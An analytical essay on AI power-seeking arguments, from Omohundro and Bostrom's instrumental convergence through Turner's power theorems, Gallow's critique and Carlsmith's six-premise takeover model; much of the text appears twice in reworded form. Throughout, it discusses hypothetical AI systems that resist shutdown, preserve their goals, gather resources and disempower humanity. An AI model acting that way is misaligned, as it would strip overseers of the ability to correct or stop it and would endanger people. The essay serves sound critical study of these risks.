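# How much AI risk arguments rest on alignment difficulty once utility maximization is dropped

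## What did the utility-maximizer assumption do in the older argument?

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their designers intend. Since the late 2000s, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that a highly capable system with other objectives would try to gain power, in the form of money, computers, influence and freedom from interference, and that humanity could lose control of its future as a result. Early versions of this argument assume that the AI maximizes a utility function. Many later versions drop that assumption and rely more heavily on the claim that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones. How much the later versions depend on this claim is determined by what the maximizer assumption contributed to the earlier ones.

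### Utility functions and maximizers

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, uses such functions to compare actions with uncertain results. For each action, one multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability given that action, and adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility:

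EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

Suppose an agent can either take an outcome worth 6 for certain or toss a coin for an outcome worth 10 or one worth 0. The certain option has an expected utility of 6 and the coin toss 5. An expected utility maximizer always picks the action with the highest expected utility, so it takes the 6.

The definition of a utility maximizer does not limit what the agent can value. An agent that ranks outcomes by the happiness of children and one that ranks them by the number of paperclips are both utility maximizers, and neither needs to be selfish, ambitious or attached to its own existence.

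### The argument from Omohundro to Bostrom

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early and influential version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He starts from goal-seeking systems, which he expects to model their own workings and improve themselves. He argues that self-improvement then pushes a system to clarify its goals and represent them as a utility function. Self-protection and resource acquisition come afterwards. He allows for exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions. Omohundro thus argues for the utility function rather than assuming it, since he holds that enough self-improvement turns whatever engineers first build into something close to a maximizer.

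In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom presents two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same means. For example, Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal that extends into the future has a reason to survive if surviving would help it advance that goal, whether or not it values survival for its own sake. Similarly, he argues that an agent will resist changes to its final goals because a future self with other goals would not work for the present ones. Bostrom mostly writes of goals where Omohundro writes of utility functions, but his agent still resembles a maximizer, because he takes intelligence to be roughly a capacity for instrumental reasoning, which includes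 searching for the best plan to achieve any goal.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses these theses to suggest that existential catastrophe may be the "default outcome" of creating a machine superintelligence. It lists self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources as convergent means. Even an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have reason to gather unlimited resources and remove threats, and humans are both possible threats and physical material. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about these dangers for years, described a vast space of possible minds in which all of humanity occupies a tiny circle. His best-known line on the subject is that an AI need not hate people to find another use for their atoms. Bostrom hedged most of his claims but Yudkowsky did not, and by 2023 he was saying that building a superhumanly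 smart AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth.

Put in order, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A sufficiently capable AI acts as the maximizer of some utility function.
2. Its intelligence puts almost no restriction on which function that is.
3. For most utility functions, survival, unchanged goals and more resources raise expected utility.
4. The AI therefore seeks these things, and comes into conflict with people, who could switch it off or alter it and who use resources it could use.
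5. A superintelligent AI would win that conflict.

Step 1 helped in two ways. First, it made the claim that AI would seek power look analytic (true by the meaning of its terms) rather than empirical (open to refutation by evidence). If an agent by definition takes whatever action most raises its expected utility, and more resources nearly always raise it, then the claim seems to need no evidence about actual machines. Second, it answered critics who thought the worry rested on reading human ambition into software. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for that reason. He remarks that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, yet most people file one to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want.

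The assumption also made small errors in the goal look fatal. Suppose that designers care about twenty things but write a utility function that covers only nineteen, that all twenty draw on the same stock of land, energy and matter, and that more of any listed thing always adds utility. A maximizer that controls the stock leaves nothing for the twentieth thing, because every unit would add utility if used for one of the other nineteen. If the missing item is breathable air, everyone dies. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, a survey by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, compares such a system to the genies and golems of folklore and to King Midas, who was ruined when his wish was granted to the letter. A modest goal doesn't obviously help either, because an agent that wants exactly ten paperclips can always use more resources to make sure it has counted them correctly.

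### Is power-seeking true of maximizers by definition?

Taken literally, the analytic claim is false. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow 2024) describes a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires nobody knows. If Sia can care about which action she takes as well as what results from it, any action available to her could be the uniquely rational one. For example, a utility function could assign 1 to every outcome in which she takes that action and 0 to every other outcome, so the action would have an expected utility of 1 and the alternatives 0. Any other pair of numbers would also work if the chosen action got the higher one, so infinitely many utility functions give the same result. An AI that shuts itself down in its first second of operation can therefore be a perfect maximizer. So can an AI that wants only to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible, since hoarding resources would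 delay it.

If power is defined as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and at no cost, it is useful to every agent by definition, but this doesn't show that a superintelligent machine would seek it. Gallow points out that cost-free birthday candles are useful to every agent in the same sense, and nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will wield birthday candles. He also separates two claims that Bostrom's wording runs together: that having a resource would help an agent, and that pursuing the resource is rational for that agent. Predicting what an AI will do requires the second claim. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their aims, yet few people set out to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. One might reply that the costs would be trivial for a superintelligence, but a cost is something the agent does not want, so anyone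 who says this has already assumed something about its desires.

What remains is a claim about likelihood: *most* utility functions would make a maximizer seek power.

### Counting options

A small calculation shows why the likelihood claim is appealing. An agent chooses between two branches. One leads to a single end state, which we can think of as being switched off, and the other leads to a choice among n end states. The agent cares only about which end state it reaches. We don't know its utility function, so we draw a utility for each of the n + 1 end states independently from the same continuous distribution.

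The agent takes the larger branch, which has n end states against one on the other side, whenever the best end state lies there. Since every end state's utility is drawn in the same way and ties have probability zero, each of the n + 1 states is equally likely to be the best. The agent therefore prefers the larger branch with probability n/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. That probability is 2/3 when the larger branch has two end states, 90 per cent when it has nine, and 99 per cent when it has ninety-nine. If staying switched on keeps thousands of possible futures open and being switched off leaves one, the calculation seems to show that the agent would almost certainly prefer to stay on.

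These probabilities depend on how we drew the utilities. Suppose n is still 2, but we draw the two utilities on the larger branch uniformly between 0 and 1, and the utility of being switched off uniformly between 0 and 2. Half the time, the off state scores above 1 and has the highest utility. The other half, all three states are equally likely to be highest, so the off state wins a third of the time. Its total chance is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, up from 1/3. A designer who made the system somewhat more favourable to shutdown than to other outcomes would have produced this shift. Correlation also changes the result. If all the utilities come from the same distribution, but those on the larger branch rise and fall together, the end states on that branch count as one and the off state's chance is 1/2. The result also depends on how we count end states, since splitting "switched off" into "switched off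 on Monday" and "switched off on Tuesday" changes the count if the agent cares about the difference.

The 2/3 figure is thus proved for an assumed distribution of goals, and we would have to observe real AI systems to learn whether their goals follow anything like it.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

The most careful formal work on the likelihood claim comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite set of states, each action leads to next states with fixed probabilities, and a reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between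 0 and 1.

They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and V\* is the highest total discounted reward that any policy could collect from state s under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s, which the agent cannot influence, and the fraction in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can move to and stay in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws.

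The main results apply when the possibilities after one action include a copy of those after another, with different states playing the same parts. Under some further conditions on how the states connect, the action with more possibilities is then optimal for most reward functions. When the agent cares about its average reward over unlimited time (γ = 1), its optimal policies also tend not to settle in any one particular state. They therefore tend to avoid shutdown, a state the agent cannot leave. In a model with the movement rules of the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though the great majority look nothing like the game's score.

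Turner and colleagues use "most" in a special sense. They take a reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. For example, a robot might be able to end up switched off, in room A or in room B, and its engineers might give a reward of 1 for being switched off and 0 for either room. Two of the three possible shuffles put the 1 in a room, so the theorem holds and most versions of this reward function favour staying on. But the robot the engineers built switches itself off every time. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffles may be likelier than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. That is a claim about how hard alignment is, and the proof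 does not support it.

They also reject the idea that optimal policies seek power by definition, and give a counterexample. From a starting state, one action leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3. The weaker position gives access to two final states, and the stronger one to those two and one more. But with independent uniform rewards, the stronger position is the better move in only one case out of three, because going there is a detour unless the extra state turns out to be the best. The odds are 2/3, as in the option-counting example, but here they favour the action that seeks less power.

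The theorems also cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes completely. Turner and colleagues say that trained systems are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable. They expect the main conclusions to carry over, but say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They still show that an incentive to avoid shutdown can arise from the layout of an environment alone, without any human-like instinct in the agent.

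### What Gallow denies

Gallow starts from the assumptions most favourable to the older argument. He assumes that Sia has desires and that, unless someone has designed them carefully, we should treat them as a random sample from all possible desires. No outcome has a higher expected utility than any other, our uncertainty is symmetric, and learning how much she likes one outcome gives us no information about the others. He then asks which of her choices we can predict with better than even odds.

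Given any two actions in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. This is consistent with the 2/3 above. Being switched off beats room A half the time and room B half the time, but Sia chooses it only if it beats both, which happens a third of the time.

When Sia has three or more actions to choose from, some biases appear. If the uncertainty about her desires follows a normal distribution, she is somewhat more likely to choose actions whose results are more predictable. An action that spreads its probability over many outcomes averages many independent utilities, so its expected utility is rarely extreme, and an action needs an extreme value to be the best option. The effect can be mild, as in Gallow's illustration, where three actions that differ in how much they leave to chance are chosen with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. The bias also gives little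 support to Bostrom's list. An agent that upgrades its own mind cannot foresee well what it will do afterwards, so this bias, if anything, makes cognitive enhancement less likely.

Gallow finds a bias towards keeping one's desires as they are, at least in many simple decisions, and another towards choices that leave more choices for later. To illustrate the second, he imagines a game in which Sia can take today's prize and stop, or wait for tomorrow's. She will very probably wait, for the same reason as in the option-counting example. He denies that this amounts to seeking survival or power. In a game of Russian roulette where each surviving player may stop unharmed or pull the trigger again, only playing on can lead to more choices, so a randomly chosen Sia leans towards pulling the trigger. The bias might not favour removing people either, since other agents tend to force decisions on an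 AI, and a world without them might offer it fewer choices.

He thinks these biases support Bostrom's conclusion weakly at best. An action can also be more likely than any alternative and still be very unlikely. For example, someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will almost certainly say neither.

Other philosophers have since challenged parts of the argument that Gallow did not reject. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation was the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found most plausible. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's case needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts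 yield the dangerous conclusion. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their paper on how humanity might survive AI, accept that some traditional convergence arguments may fail if we know nothing about an AI's goals, and regard the question as open. They propose strengthening the case with assumptions about the AI's surroundings, since systems that people constantly replace, put to work and frustrate would have more reason to want power than systems in a neutral setting. That may well be right, but it is a prediction about how people will treat AI systems, which is not part of any definition of a maximizer.

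### The empirical premises that were there all along

Random sampling is a strange model of how people make AI because, as Bales and colleagues observe, human intentions, technical limits and training data will constrain the goals of future systems. The relevant question is whether power would serve the goals these systems actually have. Bales and colleagues also direct this criticism at Gallow, whose negative results depend on the same sampling. I see no way for either side to avoid the problem. We can't infer that an AI trained to be helpful will want power from a proof that most possible goals favour it, or that a trained AI will be harmless from a proof that random goals show only slight biases.

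## What did the utility-maximizer assumption do in the older argument?

AI alignment means making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their designers intend. Since the late 2000s, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that a highly capable system with unintended objectives would try to gain power, in the form of money, computers, influence and freedom from interference, and that humanity could lose control of its future as a result. Early versions of this argument describe the AI as a maximizer of a utility function. Many later versions drop that description and rely more heavily on the claim that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones. How heavily they must rely on that claim depends on what the maximizer assumption contributed to the early versions.

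### Utility functions and maximizers

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, uses such functions to compare actions with uncertain results. For each action, one multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability given that action, and adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility:

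EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

Suppose an agent can either take an outcome worth 6 for certain or toss a fair coin for an outcome worth 10 or 0. The certain option has an expected utility of 6, and the coin toss has an expected utility of 5. An expected utility maximizer always picks the action with the highest expected utility, so it takes the certain option.

The definition does not limit what the numbers track. An agent that ranks outcomes by the happiness of children and one that ranks them by the number of paperclips are both maximizers, and neither needs to be selfish, ambitious or fond of its own existence.

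### The argument from Omohundro to Bostrom

Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) gave the argument an early and influential form. It claims that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro starts with goal-seeking systems and expects them to model their own workings and improve themselves. He argues that self-improvement then pushes a system to clarify its goals and represent them as a utility function. Self-protection and resource acquisition come afterwards. He allows for exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions. Omohundro thus concludes, rather than assumes, that enough self-improvement turns whatever engineers first build into something close to a maximizer.

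The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal that extends into the future has a reason to survive if surviving would help it advance that goal, whether or not it values survival for its own sake. He argues similarly that an agent will resist changes to its final goals, because a future self with other goals would not work for the present ones. Bostrom mostly writes of goals where Omohundro writes of utility functions. His agent still resembles a maximizer, since he takes intelligence to be roughly a capacity for instrumental reasoning, which includes searching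 for the best plan for achieving any goal.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) applies the theses to machine superintelligence. It lists self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition as convergent means, and suggests that existential catastrophe may be the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. It argues that even an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have reason to gather unlimited resources and remove threats, and that humans are both possible threats and physical material. Eliezer Yudkowsky described a vast space of possible minds in which all of humanity occupies a tiny region, and wrote that an AI need not hate people to find another use for their atoms. Bostrom hedged most of his claims, but by 2023 Yudkowsky was calling the death of everyone on Earth the most likely result of building a superhumanly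 smart AI under anything like current conditions.

Set out in order, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A sufficiently capable AI acts as the maximizer of some utility function.
2. Its intelligence puts almost no restriction on which function that is.
3. For most utility functions, survival, unchanged goals and more resources raise expected utility.
4. The AI therefore seeks these things, and comes into conflict with people, who could switch it off or alter it and who use resources it could use.
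5. A superintelligent AI would win that conflict.

The utility-maximizer assumption helped the older argument in two ways. First, it made power-seeking look like an analytic truth, one that follows from the meaning of "maximizer" just as being unmarried follows from the meaning of "bachelor". If an agent by definition takes whatever action most raises its expected utility, and more resources nearly always raise it, then the conclusion seems to need no evidence about any actual machine. Second, it gave an answer to critics who thought the worry came from reading human ambition into software. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it invites that reading. Nobody has a drive to file a tax return, he remarks, but people file to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want.

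The assumption also made small errors in the goal look fatal. Suppose that designers care about twenty things but write a utility function that covers only nineteen, that all twenty draw on the same stock of land, energy and matter, and that a little more of any listed thing always adds some utility. A maximizer that controls the stock leaves nothing for the twentieth thing, because any unit spent there would add more utility elsewhere. If the missing item is breathable air, everyone dies. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, compare such a system to the genies and golems of folklore, and to King Midas, who was ruined when his wish was granted literally. A modest goal doesn't obviously help either, because an agent that wants exactly ten paperclips can always use more resources to check that it has counted them correctly.

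### Is power-seeking true of maximizers by definition?

Taken literally, the analytic claim is false. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires nobody knows. Suppose Sia can care about which action she takes as well as about its results. Then for any action in any choice she faces, there is a utility function that assigns 1 to every outcome in which she takes that action and 0 to every outcome in which she does not. That action has an expected utility of 1, and all the others have 0. Any two numbers would work if the larger went to the chosen action, so infinitely many utility functions make that action the uniquely rational one. An AI that shuts itself down in its first second of operation can therefore be a perfect maximizer, as can one that wants only to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible and would be delayed by hoarding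 resources.

Defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without any downside makes it useful to every agent, but does not show that superintelligent machines will wield it. Gallow points out that birthday candles without any downside are useful to every agent in the same sense, and nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will wield those. He also separates two claims that Bostrom's wording runs together: that having a resource would help an agent, and that pursuing it is rational for that agent. We need the second claim to predict what an AI will do. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their aims, yet few people set out to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. Saying that such downsides would be trivial for a superintelligence already assumes something about its desires, because a downside is something the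 agent does not want.

What remains is a claim about likelihood: *most* utility functions would make a maximizer seek power.

### Counting options

A small calculation shows why the likelihood claim is appealing. An agent must choose between two branches. One leads to a single end state, which we can think of as being switched off. The other leads to n end states, and the agent can pick among them once it takes that branch. It cares only about which end state it reaches. Nobody knows its utility function, so we draw a utility for each of the n + 1 end states independently from the same continuous distribution.

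The agent takes the larger branch whenever the best end state lies there. Every state's utility is drawn in the same way and ties have probability zero, so each of the n + 1 states has the same chance of being the best, 1/(n + 1). The agent therefore prefers the larger branch, which contains n of them, with probability n/(n + 1). That probability is 2/3 when the branch has two end states, 90 per cent when it has nine, and 99 per cent when it has ninety-nine. The shape of the distribution makes no difference. If staying switched on keeps thousands of possible futures open and being switched off leaves one, the calculation seems to show that the agent would very probably prefer to stay on.

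These probabilities depend on how we drew the utilities. If n is still 2, we could draw the two utilities on the larger branch uniformly between 0 and 1, and the utility of being switched off uniformly between 0 and 2. Half the time, the off state's utility is above 1 and therefore the highest. The other half, all three utilities are equally likely to be the highest, so the off state's chance is a third. Its total chance is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, which exactly reverses the odds. A designer who made the system somewhat more favourable to shutdown than to other outcomes would have changed the distribution in this way. If we instead draw all the utilities from the same range, but the end states on the larger branch always have the same utility as each other, they count as one and the probability is 1/2. The result also depends on how we count end states. If we divide "switched off" into "switched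 off on Monday" and "switched off on Tuesday", and the agent cares about the difference, the count changes.

The 2/3 result is thus a theorem about a distribution of goals, and whether real AI systems' goals follow anything like that distribution is an empirical question.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

The best-known formal work on the likelihood claim comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, which are models in which an agent moves among a finite set of states. Each action leads to next states with fixed probabilities, and a reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards given less weight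 by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and V is the highest discounted reward that any policy could collect from state s under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s, which the agent cannot influence, and the fraction in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws.

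The main results concern symmetry. If the options available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with different states in the same roles, then the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions, under some further conditions on how the states connect. When the agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time (γ = 1), its optimal policies also tend not to settle in any given state. Shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave, so optimal policies tend to avoid it. In a model with the movement rules of the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive, although most of them do not resemble the game's score.

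When Turner and colleagues prove a result about "most" reward functions, they take one reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. Suppose a robot can end up switched off, in room A or in room B, and its engineers give a reward of 1 for being switched off and 0 for either room. Two of the three versions put the reward of 1 in a room, so the theorem holds and most versions favour staying on. But the robot the engineers built uses the original version, so it always switches itself off. Turner and colleagues note that some shuffles may be likelier than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking, but this is a claim about how hard alignment is, and the proof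 does not support it.

They also reject the idea that optimal policies seek power by definition, and give a counterexample. From a starting state, one action leads to a position with a power of 2/3, which gives access to two final states. Another leads to a position with a power of 3/4, which gives access to the same two and one more. Yet with independent uniform rewards, moving to the more powerful position is better in only one case out of three, because it is a detour unless the extra state is the best. This is the same 2/3 as in the option-counting example, but here it favours the action that seeks less power.

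The theorems are also limited to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes completely. Turner and colleagues say that learned policies are rarely optimal and that many real tasks are only partly observable. They expect the main conclusions to carry over, but they say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They did show that an incentive to avoid shutdown can arise from the layout of an environment, without any human-like instinct in the agent.

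### What Gallow denies

Gallow starts from assumptions that favour the older argument. He assumes that Sia has desires and that we should treat them as a random sample from all possible desires if nobody has designed them with care. No outcome has a higher expected utility than any other, our uncertainty about how much she likes each outcome is symmetric, and learning how much she likes one tells us nothing about the rest. He then asks which of her choices we can predict with better than even odds.

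In a one-off decision between any two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. This is consistent with the 2/3 above, because being switched off beats each room half the time but beats both rooms at once only a third of the time.

With three or more actions, some biases appear. If the uncertainty about her desires follows a normal distribution, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions with more predictable results. When an action spreads its probability over many outcomes, its expected utility averages many independent utilities and so is rarely extreme, but an action usually needs an extreme expected utility to be the best option. The effect can be mild, as in Gallow's illustration, where the probabilities of choosing three actions that leave different amounts to chance are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. The bias also does little to support Bostrom's list. An agent that upgrades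 its own mind cannot foresee well what it will do afterwards, so the bias, if anything, makes Sia less likely to choose cognitive enhancement.

Gallow finds a bias towards keeping one's desires as they are, at least in many simple decisions, and another towards choices that leave more choices for later. To illustrate the second, he imagines a game in which Sia can take today's prize and stop, or wait for tomorrow's. She will very probably wait, for much the same reason as in the option-counting example. He denies that this bias amounts to seeking survival or power. In a game of Russian roulette, Sia may stop safely, or pull the trigger and, if she survives, choose again. Because stopping ends the sequence of choices, a Sia with random desires leans towards pulling the trigger. Similarly, a world without people might offer an AI fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on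 it.

He concludes that these biases support Bostrom's conclusion weakly at best. An action can also be more likely than the alternatives and still be very unlikely. A person who has to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will almost certainly say neither.

Other philosophers have since questioned the parts of the argument that Gallow did not reject. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found most plausible. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's case needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts support the dangerous conclusion. On the other side, Cappelen,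 Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their paper on how humanity might survive AI, accept that some traditional convergence arguments may fail if we know nothing about an AI's goals, and regard the question as open. They propose to strengthen the case with assumptions about the AI's surroundings, arguing that systems people constantly replace, exploit and frustrate would be more likely to seek power with catastrophic results. That may well be right, but it relies on a prediction about how people will treat AI systems, which does not follow from the definition of a maximizer.

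### The empirical premises that were there all along

Random sampling is a strange model of how people make AI. Bales and colleagues observe that human intentions, technical limits and training methods will probably constrain the goals of future systems. The important question is whether power would serve the goals these systems actually have, which may not resemble goals in general. A proof that most possible goals favour power does not show that an AI trained to be helpful will want it. They make the same criticism of Gallow, whose negative results also depend on random sampling. His finding that random goals produce only slight biases does not show that a trained AI will be harmless.

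Bostrom (2012) names three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. If its designers can engineer its goals, one can predict that it will pursue the goals they chose. If it copies a human mind, it may inherit that mind's motives. When nobody knows its goals in any detail, one can still reason from convergent means. Someone who trusted the designers could therefore accept both of his theses, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and still expect things to go well. He says in a footnote that orthogonality concerns logical possibility and does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence a goal that respects human beings. He also asserts, in a single sentence, that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This is an early form of the premise that later authors rely on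 heavily.

Other steps were empirical as well. Omohundro's claim that self-improving systems turn into maximizers is a prediction about engineering. Bostrom's case for self-preservation covers only agents with goals about the future, and whether training produces such goals is an empirical question. Maximization alone doesn't make a small error fatal either. In the example of the twenty things, the omitted item also had to compete with the others for resources, the utility had to keep rising, and the AI had to control the stock. How much of that danger remains for a system that plans well without maximizing anything is a separate question.

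Many writers stopped relying on the utility-maximizer assumption because any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so calling an AI a maximizer doesn't help us predict what it will do unless we know which function it maximizes. Trained neural networks also don't have such a function written into them. In his 2021 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith assumes only a capable planner that understands its situation.

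## What takes the assumption's place?

### Six premises about capable planners

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divides the argument for catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. The premises concern AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which he calls APS systems. He wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and set the deadline at 2070 because he and many of his readers can expect to live long enough to see whether the forecast was right.

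1. By 2070, it will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, doing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
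5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

In premises 3 and 4, the unintended power-seeking has to come from problems with the systems' objectives. Premise 3 is the difficulty premise.

Carlsmith states his premises without mentioning a utility function, and he says he aims to avoid relying on models of utility maximization. He also pays less attention than some earlier writers to sudden jumps in capability, AI that improves itself, and a single actor coming to dominate the world.

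### What counts as an APS system

Carlsmith counts a system as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done very well. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. A system can meet this condition without being superintelligent or even good at most things. He deliberately set the bar low, and warns that some systems above it might not be very threatening.

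Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The system's behaviour must be close enough to planning that we can predict it from the system's objectives and its model of the world, whatever algorithm it runs. The game-playing programs AlphaGo and MuZero meet this condition. A thermostat does not, and neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request without using the plan to promote any objective of its own.

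A planner has strategic awareness if its model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Roughly, it could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. The rest of the argument depends on strategic awareness because an agent can seek power as a means to something else only if it can recognise that power is a means.

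### What Carlsmith does not assume

Carlsmith notes that his definition of planning does not require an explicit objective function, and that it need not be helpful to think of a planner as maximizing expected utility. Under his definition, a system can plan in some circumstances and not in others, and its objectives can be complicated, short-term or different from one situation to the next. It may be unable to modify itself or learn while in use, and it may only answer questions. It may also be hard to tell whether it is planning at all.

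The planner can even consist of parts that do not plan. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term strategy with several programs. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, another generates plans that the first rates highly, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks. None is trying to raise the company's earnings, but together they form a system that plans to do so.

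These concessions make it easier for a real machine to meet the definition, but they also remove premises that the older argument relied on. Omohundro argued that self-improvement would turn ordinary software into a utility maximizer, but an APS system may be unable to improve itself. Bostrom's case for self-preservation applies to agents with goals about the future, but an APS system may aim only to finish its current task. Carlsmith's definition includes planners that have objectives only during a task, and it gives them no reason to survive afterward. He needs a further claim to conclude that APS systems would seek power.

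### Instrumental convergence as an empirical claim

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives. If a trading program loses money because it misjudged a share price, its behaviour was unintended but not misaligned, since it was trying to do what its designers wanted. He compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, and failures like the trading program's to an employee giving a bad presentation.

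Misaligned power-seeking is misaligned behaviour in which a system actively tries to gain or keep power. Carlsmith calls a system fully PS-aligned (PS for power-seeking) if it would not do this on any physically possible input, and practically PS-aligned if it does not do this on any input it will actually receive.

Carlsmith's instrumental convergence hypothesis links misaligned behaviour in general to misaligned power-seeking. If an APS system is not fully aligned, and some of its misaligned behaviour involves strategically aware planning in pursuit of a problematic objective, then "in general and by default" we should expect it not to be fully PS-aligned either. The main reason is that power helps with most objectives, and a strategically aware planner can notice this.

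Carlsmith writes that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", but he says explicitly that the hypothesis itself is empirical, not conceptual. This fits Gallow's distinction between what would help an agent and what the agent will pursue. It also means evidence about real systems could count against the hypothesis.

He illustrates this with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The trainers rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders even locked away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could have used them to get in. This shows that a system can learn to acquire resources without being rewarded for it. It is much weaker evidence on whether training can prevent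 such behaviour, because, as Carlsmith notes, the trainers weren't trying to discourage it.

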